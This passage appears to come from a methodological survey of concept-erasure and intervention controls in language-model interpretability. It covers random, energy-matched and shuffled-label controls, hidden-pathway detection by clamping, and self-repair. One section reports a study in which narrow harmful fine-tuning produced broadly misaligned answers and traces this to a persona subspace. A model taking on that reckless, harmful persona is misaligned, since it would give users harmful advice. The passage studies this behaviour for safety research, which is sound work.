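Zhao (2025) measured this gap in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, using 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 (despair) to 5 (peace and connection). Zhao trained linear probes to predict the score from five models' representations and calculated the share of total variance along each probe's weight vector. The last two columns compare this share with the share expected for a random direction.

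| Representation | Dimensions | Variance along the learned direction | 1/d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 1.63% | 0.260% | 6 |
| MPNet-base-v2 | 768 | 2.07% | 0.130% | 16 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1,024 | 2.94% | 0.098% | 30 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 1,024 | 3.59% | 0.098% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, layer 24 | 2,048 | 4.82% | 0.049% | 99 |

Zhao also sampled 500 random directions. Their average share of the variance ranged from 0.049% to 0.259% across the five representations, almost exactly 1/d, and none reached the learned direction's share. The ratio of the learned share to the random average is largest where the hidden states have the most dimensions, which suggests that a control of equal rank becomes weaker as models grow. These shares leave out the mean, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a projection through the origin. Zhao tested only how well new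 probes could recover the score, so the experiment shows how much variance a concept direction can hold but not how a model behaves after that direction is removed.

LEACE can also remove less energy than the random control. For a two-valued concept with class-mean difference a, it removes an energy of ‖a‖² / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a). In the earlier example of two coordinates with correlation 0.9, this is 0.19, while projecting out a random direction removes 1 on average. Experimenters who use LEACE should therefore measure both energies before assuming the random control is too mild.

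### A matched-rank control in a study of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether this depends on a representation of the speaker's character that the model already has before fine-tuning. The experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had four steps:

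1. Generate a response to each of a set of prompts under a neutral system prompt.
2. Run the model on the same response twice, after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. Take the difference between the two sets of hidden states and keep its main directions, at most four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.
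4. Project these directions out on every forward pass during the harmful fine-tuning, then switch the projection off and test the model.

A judge model rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers as broadly misaligned without the projection, and 0.0% of 2,100 answers with it. Projecting out a random subspace of equal rank at the same layers gave a rate of 27.5%.

Nadaf points out that the random control matches the persona projection in rank, layers and operation, but not in the share of the hidden state it removes. In a hidden state with 5,120 dimensions, four random directions hold about 0.08% of the squared length. Nadaf had already checked that the persona subspace was not nearly empty, and concludes that it holds a much larger share. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect comes from removing these particular directions or from removing any directions the model measurably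 uses. Nadaf did not run a control matched on usage, which would separate the two explanations.

The projection was off during testing, so unnatural states could not have disturbed the answers directly, but they could still have affected what the model learned. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights to states that lacked the persona component, and those adjustments may have had little effect once the component returned. The random projection would not reveal this problem because it left the training states almost unchanged.

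The share of answers that followed the harmful training data in its own domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This loss of the narrow behaviour fits this account and also fits Nadaf's suggestion that giving reckless advice in one domain may itself depend on the persona. Nadaf adds that this measure uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that generally raised those ratings would have lowered the share. A model with a harmless fine-tune still performed its task under the same projection, but that result was guaranteed for the same reason.

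Two further experiments edited the model while it generated answers. In the first, projecting the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model removed 36.0% of the misalignment, while projecting out the random subspace removed none. This comparison has the same weakness as the main one. The second experiment added the leading persona direction to a model without harmful fine-tuning, which raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Adding a random vector of equal length had no effect. This control is better matched because adding vectors of equal length moves the hidden state by the same distance.

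### What it costs to rescale a random direction

The most direct way to match removed energy is to subtract more along the random direction. Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and length 100, and that a concept direction holds 3% of their squared length. The typical components are then

concept direction: √(0.03 × 10,000) = 17.3,
random direction: √(10,000 / 4,096) = 1.6.

Subtracting a length of 17.3 along the random direction removes about 11 times the state's component there, changing it from 1.6 to 1.6 − 17.3 = −15.7. If the mean along this direction is close to zero, natural states have a standard deviation of about 1.6 there, so the edited state lies about ten standard deviations from the centre. The concept projection sets its own component to zero, which may be an ordinary value. The rescaled control can therefore produce a more unnatural state than the concept projection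 it is meant to control for.

The match can be exact for each token or hold only on average. With an exact match, two nearly identical states, with random components of 0.1 and −0.1, move 17.3 in opposite directions and end up about 34 apart. Multiplying every random component by the same factor avoids this jump, but the edits then range from small to very large, depending on the size of the component.

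The rescaled edit may still have little effect on later layers. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction that a later computation depends on, with a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Subtracting 17.3 along the random direction therefore changes the component that the computation uses by only about 0.27. Erasing the concept changes that component by the full 17.3 if the computation depends on the concept direction.

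If the rescaled control causes no damage, that is good evidence that a displacement of this size is not always harmful, but an equally large displacement along a direction the model uses could still be harmful. If the control does cause damage, the result is hard to interpret, because the extreme value along the random direction may be responsible.

An ordinary projection can also match the energies if it removes more random directions. In this example, it must remove 3% of 4,096, or about 123 directions. No component changes sign, so the edited states are less extreme. However, the rank no longer matches, and the control removes a little of everything, including about 3% of the squared length of the concept direction.

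### Two energy-matched controls

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used rescaled controls to study models trained on both text and images. For Chameleon-7B, they computed the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, then projected this direction out while the model answered text-only questions. They measured how much more accuracy fell on a spatial task, following instructions for moving around a grid, than on evaluating logical expressions.

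Editing layers 0 to 7 produced a difference of 15.22 percentage points. With 20 random directions, each rescaled to subtract the same length from every token, the difference averaged −1.88 points with a standard deviation of 3.56, and none reached 15.22. The paper's comparison across models lists 32.0 points for the same block of layers. Both figures are far outside the range of the random controls, so the amount subtracted cannot by itself explain the selective effect.

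However, a difference between two tasks cancels any damage that affects both equally. The average would also be near zero if the rescaled directions lowered both accuracies by 20 points. Readers need the accuracy on each task to judge whether the rescaled edits were harmless.

The size of the drop on the spatial task is also suspicious. In the paper's main result, which edits only layer 5, accuracy fell by 27.6 points, from about 41% to about 14%. These questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score around 50%. The edited model therefore usually gave the wrong answer or no valid answer, and the loss of spatial information alone would not explain that.

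Distribution shift could have contributed because the projection probably removed a constant offset that separates text states from image states. Without this offset, later layers would receive text states that look partly like image states. All the test inputs were text, so the distinction between text and images could not help the model tell one input from another, but variation along the removed direction may still carry spatial information, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. Energy-matched random directions can't test for the effect of removing the offset. A projection centred on the mean of the text states could, because it would leave the offset in place.

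Billa (2026) compared LEACE with energy-matched random erasure in an appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a study of which layers change during fine-tuning. Billa erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT-base and measured the change in distance between minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ mainly in the concept. Across the three concepts and four reported layers, LEACE reduced these distances by between 0.1% and 9.9%. With energy-matched random erasure, the change ranged from a 0.7% increase to a 0.1% reduction. The appendix does not explain whether the energy was matched for each input or only on average.

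Billa takes the reduction as a sign that the erased direction carried behaviourally relevant information. That seems too strong, because the result follows almost directly from how the eraser works. A direction that separates negated from ordinary sentences contributes to the distance between them, so removing it should bring them closer. The control shows that LEACE found a direction related to the concept, but not that later layers use it.

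### Directions drawn from the activations' own variation

To avoid rescaling, the experimenter can choose control directions along which the states already vary as much as they do along the concept direction. One way is to sample from the activation covariance:

1. Subtract the mean from a large sample of natural states.
2. Multiply each state by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, and add up the results to get a vector g.
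3. Divide g by its length to get a unit direction u.
4. Measure the energy that a centred projection removes along u, and keep u only if the energy is within, say, 10% of the concept eraser's.

The covariance of g is proportional to Σ, so g tends to point in directions where natural states vary most. When many directions contribute to the variance, the expected share of the variance along u is approximately tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², compared with 1/d for a uniformly random direction. Projecting u out sets the coordinate along u to its mean and never reverses it.

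The control directions may overlap with features that the model uses. Removing them is therefore a demanding control, but any damage could come from lost information as well as from distribution shift. The control directions may also contain part of the target concept. If the concept direction accounts for 3% of the variance, its expected squared cosine with a control direction g is about 3%, so the overlap is usually small. Projecting the concept's directions out of g before normalising it removes the overlap.

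Principal components give a more exact match. The experimenter can choose a component whose variance equals the concept direction's, or combine two components p and q with variances λ and κ. The unit direction cos(θ)p + sin(θ)q has variance

cos²(θ)λ + sin²(θ)κ.

For example, if the components hold 5% and 1% of the variance, an angle of 45 degrees gives a direction that holds 3%.

A single principal component is uncorrelated with all the perpendicular coordinates, so projecting it out does not break any linear correlation. Mean projection usually breaks some, so a single component is too mild a control for it. The 45-degree combination of p and q is a closer match, because its coordinate is correlated with that of the perpendicular combination. But it may break different correlations than the concept eraser does, and may break them less severely.

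### Fitting the eraser to shuffled labels

Refitting the same eraser on shuffled concept labels keeps the fitting procedure and the number of classes the same. Whether it also removes the same amount of energy depends on the eraser.

Consider a two-valued concept with n₁ states in one class and n₀ in the other. After shuffling, each class is a random selection of states, so the difference between the class means, a, is zero on average. Each state enters a with a weight of 1/n₁ or −1/n₀, and the state itself has no influence on which. The difference is therefore a random mixture of the states' deviations from the mean, and its covariance over shuffles is

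Cov(a) = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of the sampled states. For large classes, a is approximately normal. Mean projection with shuffled labels is therefore equivalent to sampling a direction from the activation covariance. The difference gets shorter as the sample grows, but a projection depends only on its direction.

Probe weights behave differently. A probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to w = Σ⁻¹a, so their covariance is proportional to

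Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹.

The weights therefore tend to point in directions where the states vary little. INLP projects out the weight vector itself, so one round with shuffled labels typically removes even less energy than projecting out a uniformly random direction.

LEACE falls between these cases. The whitened vector a has covariance proportional to the identity matrix, so it is equally likely to point in any direction in whitened coordinates. Averaged over these directions, LEACE removes energy tr(Σ)/d, the same as a centred projection along a uniformly random direction.

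Suppose, for example, that states have 4,096 dimensions, 20 perpendicular directions each hold 4% of the variance, and the remaining directions share the other 20% equally.

| Centred control of rank one | Average share of variance removed |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random direction | 0.024% |
| Direction sampled from the covariance | about 3% |
| Mean projection, shuffled labels | about 3% |
| LEACE, shuffled labels | 0.024% |
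| One round of INLP with least squares, shuffled labels | 0.005% |

Shuffling the labels would give a good match for mean projection if the concept direction held about 3% of the variance. For INLP and LEACE, the experimenter would have to match the energy in some other way. With LEACE, the experimenter would also have to check that the fitted eraser removes anything, because software may treat the tiny covariances with shuffled labels as zero.

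If a probe is trained with a ridge penalty λ, which discourages large weights, the covariance of its weights is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹. This is nearly proportional to Σ when the penalty is very strong and to Σ⁻¹ when it is very weak.

Zhao found that ridge-probe directions fitted to shuffled scores captured more variance than random directions but much less than the direction fitted to the real scores. Removing the shuffled-score direction from the BGE representation lowered the R² of a newly trained probe only from 0.791 to 0.789, while removing the real one lowered it to 0.499. The two edits did not remove equal energy, so the comparison does not show how much an equally large edit along other directions would have lowered R².

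Shuffling the labels doesn't change the subspace that some erasers remove. Nadaf stacks the differences between reckless and cautious states and keeps their main singular directions. Swapping the two labels within a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference, which doesn't affect the singular directions. The shuffled subspace would be identical to the original, so the control would remove the persona too.

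Even when the energies match, directions from shuffled labels mix many features in arbitrary proportions, while a real concept direction may correspond to a single feature that later layers process as a unit.

### Removing other features that the model represents

Fitting the same eraser to an unrelated concept gives a control direction that does correspond to something the model represents. For example, someone studying part of speech could also erase whether a word occurs in the first half of its sentence. Ideally, the unrelated concept has as many classes as the target concept, erasing it removes about as much energy, and linear probes predict its labels about as well.

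Nadaf's study already includes subspaces that could serve as such a control. To check that the persona subspace didn't merely capture writing style, Nadaf extracted subspaces for style and topic by the same method and at the same rank. Projecting one of these out during fine-tuning would test whether removing any comparable contrast prevents misalignment. The experimenter would first need to compare how much energy each projection removes, since equal rank doesn't guarantee equal energy.

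An unrelated concept erased as a control may matter for the task, so erasing it can do damage by removing useful information. It may also correlate with the target concept, so that erasing one partly erases the other. Testing two concepts on two tasks helps with both problems. If erasing concept A mainly harms task A and erasing concept B mainly harms task B, the results can't be explained by one edit simply being more destructive than the other.

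Billa ran this kind of check by testing the erasures of negation, sentiment and entailment on five tasks. Eight of the 11 specificity checks passed.

One of the three failures was on a task where BERT had to predict "not" or "never" in template sentences. Its accuracy before erasure was 96.3%. The check may have failed because BERT did not need the erased direction for this task. Billa argues instead that the high baseline left no room to detect a drop, but accuracy had plenty of room to fall. In another failed check, erasing negation slightly improved performance on a negation task on average over the deeper layers, although it lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6.

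The features learned by a sparse autoencoder, called latents, provide many control directions. If a latent's direction has length one, setting the latent to zero removes energy equal to the fraction of tokens on which it is active times its average squared activation on those tokens. Random latents with the same frequency and magnitude as the concept's latents therefore roughly match the energy removed. Setting a latent to zero also avoids giving it an extreme value, because most latents are already zero on most tokens.

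McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to its prompt and found that in 3.8% of responses it explicitly started again and gave a better answer. They identified 26 latents whose activity differed between responses that matched their prompts and responses that did not. Zeroing these latents lowered the rate to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents of similar frequency and magnitude gave a rate of 4.2%, which was within the confidence interval of the original rate.

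Random latents matched for activity are a better control than random directions because they are also features that the model activates. The match has to hold on the steered responses themselves. In responses with a restart, the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses without one. If the experimenter matched activity on ordinary text, removing the chosen latents could still take more energy out of the steered responses than removing the random ones.

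Even a control that matches in every respect can support the wrong conclusion. Suppose the four-point network from the first section had a third coordinate, x₃, that was also 1 or −1 at random and had no effect on the output. Erasing the sign of x₃ would involve the same eraser, the same rank and equally balanced classes, and would remove exactly as much energy as erasing the sign of x₁. Accuracy would stay at 100% after erasing x₃ and fall to 50% after erasing x₁, although the network uses neither sign. The unit that causes the errors responds only to the size of x₁, so editing another coordinate cannot reveal it.

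## Testing whether later layers react to the unnatural state

Experimenters have to examine the layers after the edit to find out whether they react to the unnatural state. Distance scores only describe where the edit puts the hidden states, and matched controls only vary what it removes. A small shift can start a computation in the later layers that never runs on natural inputs, even though a larger shift can leave their output unchanged.

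### Harmless and pernicious shifts

Grant and colleagues start from shifts that later computation ignores. Let ψ be the computation that follows the edit and X a set of natural states. They define the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Adding a vector from this set to a natural state never changes the output, however far it moves the state. If ψ is multiplication by a weight matrix W, the set contains exactly the vectors that W maps to zero.

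A shift can also be harmless because it doesn't change the output of a nonlinear step. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, whose size normally rises and falls with a second coordinate. Changing the first coordinate from 3 to 1 may produce a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the sign and the output stay the same.

Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change in behaviour. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but influences the output after an edit. A dormant change has no effect in the contexts the experimenter tests but alters behaviour in others.

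A drop in accuracy after erasure shows only that the displacement was not in the behavioural null-space, not that it was pernicious.

### A mean-difference edit that works for two reasons

Grant and colleagues illustrate hidden pathways with a circuit in which a hidden state h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

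The circuit assigns an input to class A if s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds it to the class B states to turn them into class A.

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
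| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, so a success rate of 100% would not reveal how they differ. The first works only through u₃, which is a hidden pathway because it is zero on every natural state. The second works through u₁, which also identifies the natural state (1, 0, 1, 0).

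Grant and colleagues propose projecting the edited state onto the convex hull of the natural class A states and checking whether the effect remains. Here it disappears, which they take to confirm that the shift caused it. But for both edited states, the nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. The projection therefore cancels the second edit too, although that edit used a natural unit. The circuit doesn't assign the midpoint of its class A states to class A, so an effect that disappears after projection need not have come from a hidden pathway.

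### Changes that appear only in other contexts

To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal c. The class scores become

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
B: 0.25
C: u₃ + c − 1

and ties go to A. For the first edited state, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The circuit answers A, as intended, until c exceeds 0.75, and then it answers C. On natural states u₃ is zero, so C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tests the edit only with c below 0.75 would never see the problem.

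In erasure experiments, dormant changes matter most when accuracy stays the same on the tested sentences, because the edit may still affect later layers on other sentences. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, but acknowledge that testing every context is impossible.

### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether a shift is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. In the four-point network from the first section, projecting out x₁ lowers accuracy to 50%. This correctly describes the edit's effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the sign of x₁, because the damage comes from a unit that is inactive on natural inputs. Someone who only wants to disable a behaviour may not mind if the edit works through such a unit, as long as it works on every input that matters.

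The same shift can also undermine a claim about one layer without affecting a claim about the whole block of layers that contains it. If a later layer in the block cancels an edit's change to an intermediate layer, the block's output is still natural but the intermediate values are not.

For cases where a change in behaviour is what counts as harm, Grant and colleagues give a test:

1. Find the natural states nearest to the edited state, within the class the edit was meant to produce.
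2. Use PCA to find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and project the edited state onto the surface through their mean in those directions.
3. Subtract the projected state from the edited state. The difference, v, is the part of the shift that leaves the local surface.
4. Add v to a range of natural states. Classify the shift as harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

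An erased state has no target class, so it is safer to run the test against each class separately than to pool neighbours from all classes. In the four-point network, the nearest neighbours of (0, 1) are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which have their mean at (0, 1) and vary along x₁. If they are pooled, the projection leaves (0, 1) where it is, v is zero, and the test misses the harm. Taking neighbours only from the class with x₁ = 1 gives v = (−1, 0). Adding that to (1, 1) produces (0, 1) and the wrong answer, so the test detects the harm.

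### Planting pathways to obtain ground truth

Nobody knows which edits to a real language model work through hidden pathways, so researchers can't directly check a test of this kind. Liu and Chen therefore built their own hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject such as "the keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Its choice depends on the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for the other.

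A planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(uᵀx̃ − b),

where x̃ is the normalised input to a later feed-forward block and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of uᵀx̃ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. It activates only when an edit pushes the state past the threshold.

Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Edits could reach half of them by going too far along directions in which states normally vary, and the other half only by moving in directions with very little natural variation. The four families differ in where the units send their output:

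- Silent pathways use new units that write directly to the model's output.
- Hijacked pathways drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one so that it never leaves its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

To get ground-truth labels, Liu and Chen ran every edit twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. They labelled an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on. The edits included full replacement of a state, mean-difference patching at various strengths, and several versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps values along a learned direction. In total they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

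### Why distance fails among successful edits

Liu and Chen scored each detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

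On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than those that worked through the model's own computation. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. On the agreement task, these distances never scored above 0.62.

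The measures scored better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful edits and asked for which decisions more than half the margin came from a pathway. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 in this test. Large edits tend to activate pathways, so distance is of some use as a warning about edits in general, but an experimenter who already has a striking result can't use it to determine whether that result is genuine.

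These figures show that a short distance to natural states is poor evidence of a natural mechanism. They don't show that small shifts are more dangerous than large ones in ordinary models, because the pathways were designed to be easy to activate.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether a decision survives when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges. It needs no labels for the pathways:

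1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each neuron in the later feed-forward layers, record the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of its activation in each group.
2. Make the edit and note the model's answer and its logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the edited run, but clamp every later neuron to the range from natural runs with the same answer. A neuron above its range moves down to the upper limit, one below moves up to the lower limit, and the others keep their values. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the effects of earlier clamping.
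4. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped, and compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / M,

where M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. An HPC of 1 means that clamping removed as much of the decision as a typical natural run has in total. If a shift changes nothing in the later layers, clamping has nothing extra to remove.

HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task for the silent, hijacked and distributed families. Liu and Chen stress that these families are an easy test for HPC because they push individual neurons out of range, which is what clamping corrects. For silent pathways, the natural range is zero, so clamping almost repeats the operation that defines the ground truth.

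Their simpler downstream score, the fraction of later activity outside the main directions of natural variation, reached 0.57 to 0.94 on the same three families. The gap suggests that measuring the lost decision provides information that measuring unusual activity alone does not.

In-range pathways are the harder test. The table gives AUROC among successful edits. The last column is for a variant that projects each layer's activity onto the main directions of 30 nearby natural activations, then clamps it.

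| Model | Task | Nearest-neighbour distance | HPC | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
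| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps on the larger models because it can remove unnatural combinations of ordinary values. But Qwen2.5-7B remains at chance on the gender task, where only 6 of its 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

Individual scores are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC for HPC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute this to how DAS and matrix decompositions run on different hardware, so they report averages over many configurations.

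Optimisation made hidden pathways a bigger problem. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, those pathways contributed most of the decision in between 81% and 100% of its successes on the gender task. INLP, mean projection and LEACE don't optimise the model's final answer, so they aren't steered towards such pathways in the same way. Optimal ablation is, because it searches for the constant that affects the output least. Li and Janson's warning that such a constant may activate unused mechanisms is therefore plausible, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

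### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the same four models without planted pathways and added a name-completion task for three of them. With full replacement, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits had an HPC above 1 on any model and task.

Liu and Chen also tried a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, with one principal component excluded, this version succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, never with an HPC above 1. They conclude that the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

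In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1 with one component excluded. With four excluded, the counts were 47 of 155 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits to the final token at layer 20. They involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but whose activations were outside their usual ranges, rather than normally silent neurons.

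Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without planted pathways. Measured by local PCA, the candidates were 2.5 to 7 times further from natural states than full replacements at the same token. That comparison adds little, since a full replacement inserts a state that another input produced. The projection variants are better evidence. About two thirds of the candidates also scored above 1 when Liu and Chen projected onto class-wide directions before clamping, and about half did when the projection was local.

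The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only for pathways the test can detect. On models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the three visible families, but at most 2.6% of those with in-range pathways. The threshold can also miss cases where clamping reverses the decision. If an edited run has a margin of 0.3 natural margins and clamping changes it to −0.5, the answer flips but HPC is only 0.8.

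Coverage was limited too. HPC clamps feed-forward neurons only at the final token, so it can't detect a pathway through attention or at another token. For the two largest models, Liu and Chen analysed only every second feed-forward layer. They also computed the natural ranges on the same templated prompts that they edited, so ordinary text might have given wider ranges.

### Applying the clamp to an erased state

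Neither Grant and colleagues nor Liu and Chen tested concept erasure. The procedure below is inferred from their work, and its reliability for erasure is unknown.

HPC asks whether a successful edit still succeeds after clamping. An erasure experiment would ask whether a damaged answer recovers:

1. Choose a task with two answers and an equal number of inputs for each. Compute the later neurons' natural ranges separately for each answer, using other inputs.
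2. Erase the concept and record the model's answer.
3. Repeat the erased run with the later neurons clamped to the ranges for the answer it just gave, even if that answer is wrong.
4. Clamp the unedited runs in the same way, to find out how much damage the clamp does by itself.

Suppose erasure changes a model's answer from the correct "is" to "are". The clamp then uses ranges from natural runs that ended in "are", so any bias it adds should be towards "are". If the answer still returns to "is", the error probably depended on activity that does not normally accompany "are", and the erased state must somehow have kept enough information to support the right answer. This result would favour the distribution-shift explanation.

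The test works in the four-point network. The unit g is zero on every natural state, so the clamp holds it at zero. The outputs for (0, 1) and (0, −1) change from −1 and −3 to 1 and −1, and accuracy returns from 50% to 100%. Checking the two units that feed g individually would not have revealed the problem, because each is 0 on some natural states. They are both 0 only after the projection, and this pushes g outside its natural range, so the problem can be detected in a single unit one layer later.

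If accuracy doesn't recover, the result is much less informative. The model may have needed the concept, but the damage could also come from an in-range pathway, from attention, or from the eraser removing other information.

Clamping can restore the erased concept if the experimenter chooses the ranges badly. Suppose a neuron takes values from 2 to 5 on nouns and from −1 to 1 on other words, and erasure leaves it at 1.5 for every word. Clamping each word to the range for its own part of speech gives 2 for nouns and 1 for other words, which restores the distinction. Ranges based on the correct answer cause the same problem when the answer depends on the concept. For example, if the concept is grammatical number and the task is to choose between "is" and "are", the correct answer fully determines the concept.

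Choosing ranges based on the erased run's own answer adds no outside information, but it can strengthen a faint trace of the concept that the eraser left behind, because a slight preference for "is" selects the ranges for "is". Using a single range for all natural runs avoids this but detects fewer abnormalities.

The clamp can also destroy information. If a neuron's upper limit is 5 and two inputs give it values of 6 and 8, both become 5 and the difference is lost. Natural runs lose some information too, because with limits at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, about 22 neurons in a layer of 11,000 fall outside their ranges on an average input. The experimenter should therefore train new probes for the concept on the later layers, with and without the clamp, to check that any recovery in accuracy did not come with a recovery of the concept.

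### Later layers that compensate

Later layers often offset the effect of an edit, which violates clamping's assumption that the rest of the network carries on as before. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer's contribution can cause another layer to compensate, a behavior called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up the other 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

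Part of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, so normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They warn that some apparent self-repair may be just a by-product of taking the model off-distribution. Projecting a concept out through the origin also shortens the state, so the same amplification could hide part of the damage, and clamping neurons does not correct for it.

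Other compensation comes from neurons that normally work against the component. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such neurons explain much of what looks like repair. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models and set an important neuron to a series of values between its value on a true statement and its value on the matching false one. They describe each setting by a dose,

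λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the inserted value, m is the midpoint of the two natural values, and Δ is the partner statement's value minus the original. A dose of 1 is the unedited model, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the opposite value. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line in λ. Of 81 units that the edit could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the edited neuron.

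On this account, the opposing neurons are already active on natural inputs, and an edit makes them less active in proportion to the signal it removes, rather than activating anything new. Clamping would not detect this, since the neurons can stay within their usual ranges. A small drop after erasure may therefore understate how much the model relied on the concept.

The dose also shows why zero is a poor neutral value. Suppose a neuron is 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. Setting it to 9 gives a dose of 0 for both, but setting it to 0 gives −9 for the true statement and 9 for the false one, far outside the range natural inputs cover. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond full inversion, so the straight line can't predict the response there.

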